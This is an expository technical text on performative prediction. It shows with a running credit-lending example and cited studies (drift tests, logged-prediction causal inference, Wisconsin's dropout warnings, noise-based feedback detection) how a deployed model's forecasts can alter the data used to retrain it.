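Suppose borrowers ignore the forecast, but average losses rise by 0.1 every month for outside reasons. The bank refits each month, so its forecast also rises by 0.1. Each update of 0.1 is then followed by a change of 0.1 in the data, so the difference quotient and the regression slope are both 1. If the monthly rise grows by 5% each month, both estimates are 1.05, and the bank wrongly concludes that retraining diverges. Observing more loans makes the estimates more precise but does not correct this error.

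It is often hard to tell from the data which kind of change has occurred. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, gave the example of a hospital whose mix of patients changes both because the population ages and because a new triage model alters which patients arrive. Competitors are another source of outside change. Zhang and colleagues described banks that share a pool of applicants. When one bank tightens its criteria, more applicants turn to the others, whose data then change even if their own models do not.

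Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, included both kinds of change in one model. In round t, the data come from

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ.

Here Pₜ is a distribution that does not depend on the deployed model but can change over time, and αₜ is its share of the data. The stable point now moves whenever αₜ or Pₜ changes. Lee and Zrnic proved that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable point by at most (1 − αₜ)εβ/γ. People who do not respond to the model therefore make retraining more stable, but retraining has to track a stable point that can move.

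Suppose three quarters of borrowers respond to the forecast with a = 1.2, while the remaining quarter ignore it and have an average loss of mₜ. The overall average is

0.75(1 + 1.2θ) + 0.25mₜ = 0.75 + 0.9θ + 0.25mₜ.

The factor is now 0.9, so retraining converges if mₜ stays constant, although it would diverge if everyone responded. The stable point is 7.5 + 2.5mₜ. If mₜ rises by 0.1, the average loss at a given forecast rises by only 0.025, but the stable point moves by 0.25. If this rise coincides with an update of 0.1, the difference quotient is 1.15, and the bank wrongly concludes that retraining diverges.

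Lee and Zrnic simulated retraining on credit data from 30,000 people and added up how much worse the deployed models did than each round's stable point. When they redrew the outside distribution Pₜ every round, the total was lower if that distribution's share of the data fell quickly. When they kept Pₜ fixed, the total was lower if its share stayed large. They chose Pₜ and the mixing weight αₜ themselves, but a bank observes only the mixture and cannot separate its parts without further assumptions.

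One such assumption is that outside change continues at the same pace. The bank can then leave its model unchanged for a few months, measure how fast the data change, and subtract this from the change after an update. In the example of steadily rising losses, this gives the correct response of zero. The method fails if outside change is irregular, or if the bank tends to retrain just when economic conditions are shifting. To avoid the assumption, the bank would have to give different predictions or models to comparable people at the same time.

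### Tests for drift that a model causes

Companies that receive data continuously often use drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when the data change. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, tested two common ones on simulated data streams in which predictions made some kinds of cases more frequent. ADWIN, which monitors the features for changes, reliably detected all but the weakest feedback when paired with a simple classifier. DDM, which monitors the error rate for increases, failed throughout because this feedback could make the classifier more accurate. Neither detector can show whether the model caused the change.

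Gower-Winter and colleagues designed CheckerBoard, a test that temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. It divides the range of one feature into blocks, predicts 1 in some and 0 in the others, and swaps the 1s and 0s after a set number of cases. If predictions influence the data, the frequency of cases should change differently where the imposed predictions are correct and where they are wrong. Drift from other causes is unlikely to follow the same pattern of swaps. CheckerBoard compares the two sets of changes with a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be larger than those in another.

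Each setting had 50 simulations of 100,000 cases. The feedback strength is how much a single prediction raises or lowers the weight of similar cases in the stream. The weights start between 0 and 1. The table gives the share of simulations in which the test reported feedback.

| Feedback strength | Predictions make similar cases rarer | Predictions make similar cases more common, in one class only |
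|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The researchers set the significance level at 1%, but the test raised a false alarm in 10% of the table's simulations without feedback, and in up to 20% in other experiments. An alarm is therefore weaker evidence than the significance level suggests. The test also missed all feedback in a credit card dataset where only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, and it did poorly when outside changes came faster than the swaps. Detection also declined when an ordinary classifier handled a quarter of the cases, because the classifier soon brought the data to a stable state. A deployer who waits until retraining has settled may find no drift even if the population responds strongly.

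CheckerBoard requires the deployer to make some predictions that it knows to be wrong. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, studied a simpler test that assigns predictions of 0 or 1 at random and compares the outcomes. If the outcome occurs with probability p₀ after one prediction and p₁ after the other, their formula for the number of cases needed in each group, at a significance level of 5%, is

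N = 3.84 · [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²].

For default rates of 10% and 12%, the expected test statistic only just reaches the threshold with about 1,900 cases per group, so a test of that size misses the difference about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,800 cases per group.

Small effects take far more data to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl applied the test to records from an online fashion store that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. In the full menswear data, position had a very small but statistically significant effect on clicks. The test found this effect in 9% of samples of 10,000 and 52% of samples of 100,000. Detecting an effect does not show whether retraining converges, because even a response far below γ/β is detectable with enough data.

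### Slow responses

The distribution map describes a population that has fully responded, but a deployer may collect new data long before then. *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (2022) gives the example of a new parking price. Drivers may not notice it at first, and responding may require an inconvenient change of routine. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a simple version of this model, in which a share λ of the population stays as it was in each period and the rest moves to D(θ).

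If the population has settled under the old model when the bank deploys a new one, a share 1 − λᵏ of the response is visible after k periods. For λ = 0.8, this share is 20% after one period, 36% after two and 67% after five, and it first passes 90% after eleven. With a = 1.2, a bank that compares the data after one period measures a response of 0.24 and wrongly concludes that retraining is safe. If it knows λ, it can correct the estimate by dividing it by 0.2, but this also multiplies the standard error by five. Waiting eleven periods would reveal most of the response but also let eleven periods of outside change affect the comparison.

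Often the population never has time to settle. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, contrasted drug trials, which take so long that people adapt between updates, with traffic forecasts, which can change before drivers have adapted. If the bank in the example refits every period on the latest data, the regression of each forecast on the one before has a slope of

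λ + (1 − λ)a.

| True response a | Slope if borrowers respond at once | Slope if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| −1.2 | −1.2 | 0.56 |

With a = 1.2, the forecasts still diverge, but their distance from the stable point grows by only 4% per round, which is hard to detect in a short record. With a = −1.2, the delay makes retraining converge, much as a penalty for moving away from the previous model would. With a = 0, borrowers ignore the forecast, but the slope is still 0.8 because losses are returning to normal after an earlier disturbance and the forecasts follow them. The bank can recover a by subtracting λ from the slope and dividing by 1 − λ. However, a standard error of 0.1 in the slope becomes 0.5 in a, even if the bank knows λ exactly.

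A single λ may also be too simple. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) studies populations in which some groups respond sooner because they get the necessary information and resources earlier. Suppose half of the borrowers have λ = 0.2 and the other half have λ = 0.95. The bank would see about 43% of the full response after one period and 53% after two. If it fitted a single λ to these two observations, it would conclude that the response was almost complete and estimate the full response at about 0.67 when the true value is 1.2.

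Longer records can help separate delay from other influences if the bank knows the form of the response. Tsoy and colleagues simulated a population in which the average outcome depends on the latest prediction, its own previous value and a fixed level it would return to without the model. The simulated forecaster made extreme predictions at random for four periods, estimated all the parameters from the outcomes, and then quickly reached the forecasts that the theory predicts. The population followed exactly the equation that the forecaster fitted, including the fixed level. If that level drifted, as it might for a bank during a recession, a forecaster fitting the same equation could mistake part of the drift for an effect of its forecasts.

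## Inferring the effect of predictions from logged data

Comparing one deployment with the next gives a wrong estimate when something else that affects outcomes changes between them. A bank that records the prediction it gave each applicant can instead look for the effect of predictions among applicants who faced the same model at the same time. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Frances Ding and Yixin Wang worked out when this is possible. They fit a second model that predicts a person's outcome from their features and the prediction they received. If the second model captures the true effect of predictions, the bank can estimate how borrowers would respond to a planned model before deploying it, by feeding the planned model's predictions into the second model.

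### The causal diagram and the target

The diagram has three variables: the features X, the prediction Ŷ and the outcome Y. An arrow runs from X to Ŷ because the model computes the prediction from the features. Another runs from X to Y because heavily indebted applicants default more often whatever the bank predicts. The third runs from Ŷ to Y because the forecast determines the interest rate. The target is

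μ(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

which is the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. The "do" marks an intervention.

The diagram assumes that features do not respond to the model, that each person responds only to the prediction itself, and that no one's outcome depends on the predictions other people receive, though any of these assumptions can fail in practice. Kim and Perdomo (2022) named this special case of performative prediction "outcome performativity" in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*. In their setting, people's features come from a fixed distribution, and a yes-or-no outcome occurs with probability p*(x, ŷ), where the function p* is the same whatever model is in use. Their main example is a school system that predicts which students will graduate. The prediction can change whether a student graduates, but it cannot change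 past test scores. The definition excludes borrowers who rearrange their finances to get a better score.

In this setting, a bank that ignores its own predictions makes an error that more data cannot remove. Suppose the average outcome is r(x) + aŷ, where r(x) is the direct effect of the features and a is how strongly the outcome responds to the prediction ŷ. If the bank fits outcomes to features alone while model f is in use, it learns r(x) + a·f(x). When it deploys another model f′, the true average becomes r(x) + a·f′(x), so the mean squared error of its fitted estimate rises by a² times the average squared difference between the predictions of f and f′.

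If the model is deterministic, a bank that kept the model and its inputs can recompute the forecasts later. It can't recompute random noise or a loan officer's adjustments, so it has to log the forecasts it issued. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang noted that benchmark datasets rarely include logged predictions, which has held back research on performative effects.

A complete log also removes a common worry in causal inference, that some hidden factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. Here the treatment is the prediction, which the model computes only from its inputs and perhaps some independent noise, so no hidden factor remains if the log contains all the inputs. However, the inputs may determine the prediction so closely that its effect on the outcome can't be separated from theirs.

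### Why one deterministic model is not enough

Suppose each applicant has a single feature x, their level of debt, and the average loss on a loan is x + 0.6ŷ. The bank has deployed the model ŷ = 2x. Average losses are then x + 1.2x = 2.2x, and the bank tries to recover the coefficients on x and ŷ from its log.

| Possible relation | Average loss under the deployed model, ŷ = 2x | Average loss under a new model, ŷ = x |
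|---|---|---|
| x + 0.6ŷ (the truth) | 2.2x | 1.6x |
| 2.2x, with no response to the forecast | 2.2x | 2.2x |
| 1.1ŷ, with no direct effect of debt | 2.2x | 1.1x |

All three relations fit the log perfectly, as does any other pair of coefficients in which the one on x plus twice the one on ŷ equals 2.2. They differ only in what they imply a new model would do. The same problem occurs in regressions with two perfectly correlated inputs, where the data determine the combined effect but not how to divide it between them. Regression software may still return an answer. A common default is to choose the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares, which here are 0.44 on x and 0.88 on ŷ. The response of 0.88 comes from this default and would change if the bank measured debt in different units.

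Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang proved that the target is not identifiable without further assumptions when the data are logged under a deterministic model f, however complicated the true relation is. Such a log lacks overlap, which means that people with the same features never receive different predictions. Because every logged prediction equals f(x), the function h(x, ŷ) = μ(x, f(x)), which ignores its second argument, fits the log exactly as well as μ does. If outcomes depend on predictions, however, h gives wrong answers for some other model.

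Comparing average outcomes between people with high and low predictions doesn't reveal the effect of the predictions either. The model gave them different predictions because their features differ, so their outcomes would probably differ even if nobody responded to the predictions. Gower-Winter and Krempl pointed out that the same holds when a human expert made the logged predictions.

### Random predictions

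If the bank's forecasts include some randomness, applicants with the same debt receive different forecasts, and the bank can compare their outcomes. The average of Y among people with features x and prediction ŷ then equals μ(x, ŷ). This requires no assumption about the shape of the response, which can be curved and can differ between rich and poor applicants.

The log supports conclusions only about predictions that the old model could have issued. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang call this condition output overlap. It requires that, for every x, the old model had a positive probability of issuing whatever the new model would predict. Suppose the bank adds noise of at most 0.5 to its forecast of 2x. An applicant with a debt of 1 then receives a forecast between 1.5 and 2.5, so the log contains no direct evidence about a new model that would predict 1 for that applicant. Unbounded noise, such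 as the Laplace noise that some organisations add to protect privacy, satisfies the condition for every new model, although predictions far from 2x remain rare in the data.

Kim and Perdomo showed how to learn good decision rules for many different objectives at once, without restricting how predictions affect outcomes, but their algorithm also needs data in which decisions were assigned uniformly at random. Lenders can seldom provide such data because random forecasts would mean random interest rates, and Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang doubted that regulators would allow them. A company may also worry that adding noise to its predictions would make its service worse.

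Randomness sometimes comes from outside the prediction model. If a forecast affects borrowers only through their interest rate, its effect can be estimated as long as rates vary among similar applicants. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggested that a bank might address this kind of feedback by predicting default for a given interest rate. But if loan officers set rates using impressions that the log does not contain, hidden factors are again a problem. Measurement error can also help. Two students with equal ability may get different scores on an admissions test, and therefore different predictions of how they will do in college. To use this variation, an analyst has to know how large the test's errors are.

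### A deployed model more complex than the true relation

A deterministic model can also reveal the response if its predictions follow a pattern that the features alone could not produce. Suppose again that average losses are bx + aŷ, with a straight-line direct effect of debt, but the bank has deployed the quadratic model

ŷ = dx + cx².

The second model looks for coefficients b′ and a′ such that b′x + a′ŷ matches average losses at every level of debt. Substituting the deployed model into both sides gives

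(b′ + a′d)x + a′cx² = (b + ad)x + acx².

The terms in x² must match, so a′c = ac. If c is not zero, a′ = a, and the terms in x then give b′ = b. For example, with b = 1, a = 0.6 and the model ŷ = 2x + 0.5x², average losses are 2.2x + 0.3x². The ratio of the x² coefficients in the losses and the forecast, 0.3/0.5, gives the response of 0.6. If c = 0, the data determine only the sum b + ad, as in the table above.

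Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang generalised this example. They assume the prediction has a separate, linear effect that is the same for everyone, and that the direct effect of the features belongs to a known class of functions, such as straight lines. The response is identifiable if no rescaling of the deployed model belongs to that class. They call such a model overparameterized relative to the class, and argue that this is common because modern models are often more complex than the relation they describe.

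The weak point is the assumption that the direct effect is linear. If no borrower responded to the forecast and average losses were 2.2x + 0.3x², the bank's log would look exactly the same, and a second model that assumed a linear direct effect would again estimate a response of 0.6. No amount of data could reveal this mistake. The mistake is also likely, because a bank usually deploys a quadratic model when past losses looked quadratic.

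Retraining makes the response harder to estimate by removing the pattern that identifies it. In the example, each refit multiplies the quadratic term by 0.6, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.3, 0.18 and 0.108, and the model approaches the stable point ŷ = 2.5x. There, the forecast is proportional to the direct effect of debt, so the response can no longer be identified. The same is true of any stable model that equals the average outcome at every x. Such a model satisfies f(x) = r(x) + a·f(x), so f = r/(1 − a), which belongs to the same class as r. Suppose debts are spread evenly between 0 and 2, losses have a variance of 1 around their average, and the bank has 10,000 loans. If the bank also fits an intercept, the standard error of a is about 0.07 under the first quadratic model and 0.86 after five refits.

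### Discrete predictions

Many models issue a label instead of a number. Suppose the bank labels applicants high risk if their debt x exceeds 1, and the label raises the average loss by 0.6. If the average loss would otherwise equal x, it is close to 1 just below the cutoff and close to 1.6 just above it. Debt changes smoothly across the cutoff, so it cannot explain the jump, and the bank can attribute the 0.6 to the label. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

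Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang proved that such data identify the effect for everyone, not only near the cutoff, if two conditions hold. The features must be continuous and have a smooth direct effect on the outcome. The average outcome must also be separable, meaning that it is a function of x plus a function of ŷ. Then, wherever the label stays constant, the slope of average losses equals the slope of the direct effect. Adding up these slopes between two levels of debt gives the direct part of the difference in losses, and the rest is the effect of the label.

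If the effects are not separable, the jump gives the effect only for people near the cutoff. The label might raise losses by 0.6 for applicants with a debt of 1 and by nothing for those with a debt of 3, but we could not learn this from the log because it contains no low-risk labels at a debt of 3. The design also fails if applicants can adjust their debt to land just below the cutoff, or if something else changes there, such as a separate rule under which the bank demands collateral.

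### Experiments with census data

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang tested the method on census records of about 200,000 people in California. The features, such as age, education and occupation, were real, but the researchers simulated the response to predictions. They fitted a linear relation between features and income, then generated each person's outcome as the sum of the fitted value, the person's prediction multiplied by *a*, and random noise with variance 1.

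The training data used predictions from a model fitted to real incomes, and the test data used predictions from a very different model, fitted to randomly shuffled incomes. The experiment then compared second models with and without the prediction as an input, repeating each test ten times.

When the deployed model was linear and deterministic, adding the prediction as an input made the second model worse. The second model put all the weight on the prediction and estimated outcomes as (1 + a)ŷ. Without that input, it multiplied the original relation between features and income by 1 + a. Both versions fit the training data, but their errors differ under the test model. Let d be the difference between the original relation and the test model's prediction for a given person. Apart from random noise, the version with the prediction is off by d, whatever the value of a, and the version without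 it is off by a·d. Including the prediction therefore increases the error whenever a is below 1. At a = 0, when predictions have no effect, the version without the prediction is correct, while the version with it is still off by d.

The researchers then changed the deployed model in three ways. They added normally distributed noise to its predictions, gave it squares and products of the features as extra inputs, or rounded its predictions. In each case, the version of the second model that took the prediction as an input performed as well as a model trained directly on data from the test deployment. The error of the version without that input kept growing with a.

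Further experiments fixed the response at 0.5. When the direct effect was a neural network with three hidden units, including the prediction helped once the deployed network had more than three hidden units. With 200,000 training points, even a little noise in the predictions was enough. With 5,000 points, the error grew and became more variable as the test model moved further from the old one. The debt example shows why. The log determines average losses under the old model ŷ = 2x precisely, so an error of 0.1 in the estimate of a hardly matters for a new model ŷ = 2.1x, but it shifts the predicted loss by 0.2x for ŷ = 4x. The researchers therefore recommended updating the model in small steps and collecting new data along the way.

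These experiments show that standard regression finds the effect when the assumptions hold. The researchers specified a response that was linear, separable and the same for everyone, so the experiments don't show how often the assumptions hold in practice.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Researchers had a chance to use a discontinuity in a real system, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System. The state's education department ran it from 2012 to 2023 to predict each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. The system used more than 40 features and labelled each student as low, moderate or high risk. Schools could look up the labels online, and the department advised them to help high-risk students first. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 students who had received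 predictions in eighth grade.

About 97% of students with a low-risk label graduated on time, compared with 83% of those with a moderate-risk label and just under 70% of those with a high-risk label. These gaps mostly reflect how well the system ranked students. Interpreting them as causal effects would imply that the high-risk label does great harm, when it should raise a student's chance of graduating if the warnings work.

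The system gave each student a score between 0 and 1, with a margin of usually about 0.03 on each side. It labeled students high risk if the top of this range was below 0.785, low risk if the bottom was above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues compared students just above and just below each boundary, using only districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. They fitted a straight line to graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

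| Change of label | Largest distance from the cutoff | Students | Estimated change in graduation rate (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | 0.01 | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high | 0.005 | 952 | +5.7 | −4.0 to +15.5 |
| Moderate to high | 0.01 | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Moderate to high | 0.02 | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to +7.3 |

A high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the interval includes zero, so the Wisconsin jump that Farina and Perdomo cited is uncertain. The design held up well, since students on the two sides of the cutoff had similar attendance, family incomes and other features, and there was no sign that anyone had pushed scores across it. But the sample was too small, and detecting an effect of 4.8 points 80% of the time would have required about four times as many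 students within 0.01 of the cutoff. At the same rate, that would take about 16 yearly cohorts, and the system did not run for that long.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also tried predicting from predictions on the same students. Each year's model was deterministic, but the department retrained it annually, so students with the same features could receive different predictions in different years. A model that received the system's score and label as inputs was no more accurate than one that did not. Both had a mean squared error of 0.052 (95% interval 0.050 to 0.054). The researchers warned that the yearly changes may not have provided enough overlap. The comparison was also too coarse to detect an effect of 4.8 points. About 11% of students received a high-risk label, so with an effect of that size, knowing the label would lower the squared error by only about 0.0002, even if the other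 features did not help predict who received it.

The study measures the total effect of a label, including whatever schools did in response, which could have been tutoring, counselling or nothing. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. With records of the schools' responses, researchers could have investigated whether labelled students got no help or got help that didn't work.

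Predictions can also have a large effect on individuals even when changing the model has a small effect overall. If the department had raised the cutoff for the high-risk label by 0.01, about 940 students in the districts studied would have moved from moderate to high risk. With each student's chance of graduating 4.8 percentage points higher, about 45 more of them would have graduated, or 0.02% of the 215,000 students.

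### From the effect of predictions to the sensitivity

The convergence condition concerns the response to a change in the model's parameters, whereas μ describes the response to a change in one person's prediction. If only outcomes respond, the conversion is simple. Suppose that changing a prediction by one unit never changes the average outcome for that person's features by more than a, and that the spread of outcomes around the average stays the same. Each applicant under model θ then has a counterpart under θ′ with the same features, whose outcome differs by at most a times the difference between the two predictions. Writing f_θ for the prediction function of model θ, this gives

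W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ a · E|f_θ(X) − f_θ′(X)|.

The bank bounds ε by multiplying a by the largest average change in predictions per unit change in the parameters. For the model ŷ = θx with an average debt of 1, a unit change in θ changes predictions by 1 on average, so a response of 0.6 gives ε = 0.6. The bound also holds for yes-or-no outcomes, where a change of 0.1 in the probability moves the data by 0.1 on average. It can fail if predictions change the spread of outcomes, since μ contains only averages.

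With squared error, the bank can skip ε and use a directly. In linear regression with any number of features, if average outcomes are b·x + aŷ, the refit is θₖ₊₁ = b + aθₖ, so the contraction factor is |a| in every direction. The general bounds lose this information. Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean zero, and the average square of one is ten times that of the other. The bound κ/γ, based on the shift in the average gradient, is then 10a. For a = 0.6 it is 6, so the condition appears to fail badly even though the distance to the stable point shrinks by 40% each round.

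The argument extends to nonlinear models if the permitted prediction functions form a convex set. The refit is then the permitted function closest to μ(x, f_θ(x)) in mean squared distance. Moving two points to their closest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them. Each round therefore multiplies the root-mean-square distance between the models' predictions by at most a, and retraining converges if a is below 1. The proof does not cover neural networks, because their prediction functions do not form a convex set.

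The bank still needs an upper limit on the response for all applicants and all predictions it might issue. A randomised log gives estimates only for predictions that occurred, and a discontinuity gives an estimate only for people near the cutoff. Separability would extend either result to everyone, but those data can only partly test that assumption.

This approach fails if the features also respond to the model, and in many credit simulations only the features do. In the credit test by Mofakhami and colleagues, the prediction had no causal effect on default, so even a perfect estimate of that effect would have made the population appear not to respond to the model. The effect is also zero in their counterexample with the steep model, although retraining never converges there. The bank has to compare the features under different models to detect this kind of response.

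## Adding random noise to live predictions

A bank with a deterministic model can create the missing overlap by adding a small random number to each forecast before acting on it. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) developed this method for a search engine in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*. The operator publishes each prediction with a little noise, has the model score the same item again in the next period, and regresses the new prediction on the noise. If the two are related by more than chance, the published predictions have changed the data the model reads.

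### Feedback through unknown channels

*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) gives an example of such feedback. A classifier estimates whether a search query has commercial intent, and one of its features is the expected cost of a click on an ad. Another team starts fetching more ads for queries with high scores. More advertisers then compete for the same space, clicks become more expensive, and the classifier gives those queries even higher scores. The company rarely retrains the classifier because that would require new hand-labelled data, so its rule stays the same while its inputs change.

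If this were the only channel, engineers could switch off the other team's rule for some queries and compare the scores. But in a large system many models use each other's outputs, and there may be no complete list of channels. Today's and tomorrow's scores are also strongly correlated even without feedback, because a query has similar features on both days.

The noise comes from a random number generator, so it is independent of the query's features and of outside events. It shifts the published prediction and can affect later data only through that shift. Economists call such a variable an instrument. A recession, for example, raises losses just as much for borrowers with positive noise as for those with negative noise, so it does not bias the slope. The operator does not need to know how predictions affect the data, but everyone who uses the predictions must get the noisy version. If one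 team still reads the raw scores, the regression leaves out that team's response.

### The feedback slope and its standard error

Let ŷ be the current prediction for a case, ν the noise added to it, and u the next prediction the model would make if it had never published anything. If feedback is linear with slope ρ, the next prediction is

u + ρ(ŷ + ν).

The noise is independent of u and ŷ, so its covariance with the next prediction is ρ times the variance of the noise. This gives the estimate

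ρ̂ = Cov(next prediction, ν) / Var(ν).

All other variation in the next prediction acts as error. If its variance is τ², the noise has variance σ² and there are n independent cases, then

Var(ρ̂) ≈ τ² / (nσ²).

The table assumes τ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25.

| Cases | Standard error of the slope | Slope that a test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.056 |
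| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.018 |

Halving the noise doubles the standard error, and offsetting this takes four times as many cases. A standard error of 0.01 requires noise of 0.5 with 10,000 cases but only 0.005 with 100 million, so the method suits a search engine better than a small lender.

The current prediction usually carries a lot of information about the next one, and using it makes the estimate more precise. Let m(ŷ) be the average next prediction for cases whose current prediction is ŷ. The operator can estimate m from the same data, subtract it from each next prediction, and regress the remainder on the noise. Suppose m(ŷ) varies across cases with a standard deviation of 2, while next predictions vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without the subtraction, τ² is 4.25, and 100,000 cases give a standard error of 0.026. Subtracting m(ŷ) reduces τ² to 0.25 and the standard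 error to 0.006. The regression without the subtraction would need 17 times as many cases to match this precision. Wager and colleagues proved that no other linear unbiased estimate is more precise if m is known and the remaining variance is the same for all cases.

### Curved feedback and jumps

Feedback need not be linear. The other team might fetch extra ads only for scores above a cutoff, which would make the feedback jump there. Wager and colleagues therefore replaced the straight line with a function f, so that the next prediction is u + f(ŷ + ν). Subtracting the average for cases with the same current prediction leaves

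f(ŷ + ν) − E[f(ŷ + ν)] + error,

where the average E is over the noise alone. They wrote f as a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces, plus a step at the suspected cutoff. Ordinary least squares then estimates the height of the step and the shape of the curve.

The analyst has to choose the location of the step in advance. Fitting a straight line to a jump gives a slope that depends on the amount of noise. For cases exactly at the cutoff, a jump of 0.2 gives a slope of 0.32 when the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.25, and a slope of 0.8 when the standard deviation is 0.1.

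The method cannot determine the overall level of f. If publication raised every next prediction by the same amount, the differences between cases would not change, so Wager and colleagues set the average feedback to zero by convention. This limitation matters for estimating the total effect of publishing, but not for telling whether differences between predictions grow or shrink.

Joining the local estimates into one curve requires assuming that feedback is additive, meaning that two cases with the same published prediction get the same boost whatever their other features. Feedback must also depend only on the latest published prediction. If borrowers respond slowly, the bank can also regress losses in later periods on the same noise. In the earlier example, only 0.24 of the full response of 1.2 is visible after one period. If the bank draws fresh noise each period, the slopes for successive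 periods are 0.24, 0.192, 0.154 and so on, which add up to 1.2.

### The search-engine pilot

Wager and colleagues tested the method on a classifier in use at a search engine. The company was about to connect the classifier more closely to other predictive systems, which raised concern about harmful feedback. The researchers used about 100,000 records from historical logs, half to fit the classifier and half to simulate feedback. They simulated five periods and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each.

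The feedback came from about half a dozen rules. If a certain feature was high and the published prediction was above zero, a rule raised that feature by a random amount in the next period. The predictions were log-odds, so zero meant a probability of 50%. Because the increase depended on the feature as well as the prediction, the rules violated the additive assumption, and no function f could describe the feedback exactly.

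In a simulation, the researchers could also calculate what the predictions would have been without feedback. They used those predictions to find the additive curve closest to the true feedback, then compared their estimate with it. The estimate recovered the shape of the curve, though not perfectly. The average feedback was well within the classifier's normal noise, so the method detected an effect that would have been hard to see in the predictions alone.

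The pilot shows that the estimate can tolerate some violation of its assumptions. It is weaker evidence about live use, because no user or other system responded to the noise. The researchers also included a step at zero, where their own rules took effect. They accurately recovered the feedback function in all six further simulations with additive feedback, one of which had zero feedback. The estimates were better at low probabilities, where most of the simulated predictions lay.

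### From the feedback slope to the sensitivity

The feedback slope describes a model that stays fixed, so it leaves out the effect of refitting. If a linear model has weights w, and each unit of published prediction shifts the features by the vector γ, the slope is w·γ. It depends on both the population's response and the current model's weights.

In the running example, the feedback slope and the sensitivity are equal in size for a suitable fixed rule. Suppose the bank gives each borrower a forecast of θ + ν, so that their loss is 1 + a(θ + ν) plus an error with variance 1. If the rule uses each borrower's latest loss as the next forecast, that forecast rises by a for each unit of noise. The feedback slope is therefore a, which is also the factor in retraining, and its absolute value is the sensitivity. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 and 10,000 loans, the standard error is 0.04. An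 estimate of 0.6 then has a 95% interval from about 0.52 to 0.68, which excludes 1.

Perdomo and colleagues gave another example in which the response to predictions equals the factor in retraining. A coin's chance of heads is ½ + μx + εθx, where x is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts ½ + θx. Raising a prediction by 0.1 raises the chance of heads by 0.1ε, so the response to predictions is ε. Refitting the model changes θ to μ + εθ, so the factor in retraining is also ε. Regressing the outcomes of the flips on the noise added to the predictions would estimate ε.

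With other fixed rules the feedback slope can be misleading. In the table, a = 1.2, so refitting the bank's one-number forecast always diverges.

| Fixed rule for a borrower's next prediction | Feedback slope | Factor when the bank refits its forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The latest loss | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A constant plus half the latest loss | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| A function of the borrower's age | 0 | 1.2 |

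In the last row, the noise changes borrowers' losses but not their ages, so the model's predictions show no feedback. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* makes the same distinction, and notes that sequences of predictions alone cannot reveal how predictions affect outcomes. The bank can instead regress the losses on the noise, which gives 1.2 in all three rows. If features respond too, it can regress each feature on the noise, as Chamandy and colleagues did with the single feature in a simulation. These regressions give responses per unit of prediction, which the bank must still convert to responses per unit of the parameters, unless it measures the distance between models by their predictions, as Mofakhami and colleagues did.

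Noise has an advantage over past updates when the response differs between groups, because it is added to the prediction for every loan. In the earlier example, with a slope of 0.2 for mortgages and 1.5 for business loans, the updates were almost entirely in the mortgage direction and hid the stronger response of business loans. If 9,000 of 10,000 loans are mortgages, the slope for all loans is 0.33, which still looks safe. But a separate regression on the 1,000 business loans, with noise of 0.25, has a standard error of 0.13 and an interval of about 1.25 to 1.75. Wager and colleagues suggested splitting the data like this, for example by region.

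### Responses that small noise can miss

Small noise shows how people respond to predictions close to the ones they already receive. In an earlier example, the bank had tried forecasts up to 1.4 and did not know that demanding collateral from borrowers with forecasts above 2 would cut their average loss by 0.6. If the bank added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a forecast of 1.4 would almost never reach 2, because the noise would have to be six standard deviations above its mean. With a standard deviation of 0.25, about 82 of 10,000 borrowers would cross the threshold and have to provide collateral because of the noise alone. If individual losses have a variance of 1, the standard error of those borrowers' average loss is 0.11, so the bank would probably notice the drop.

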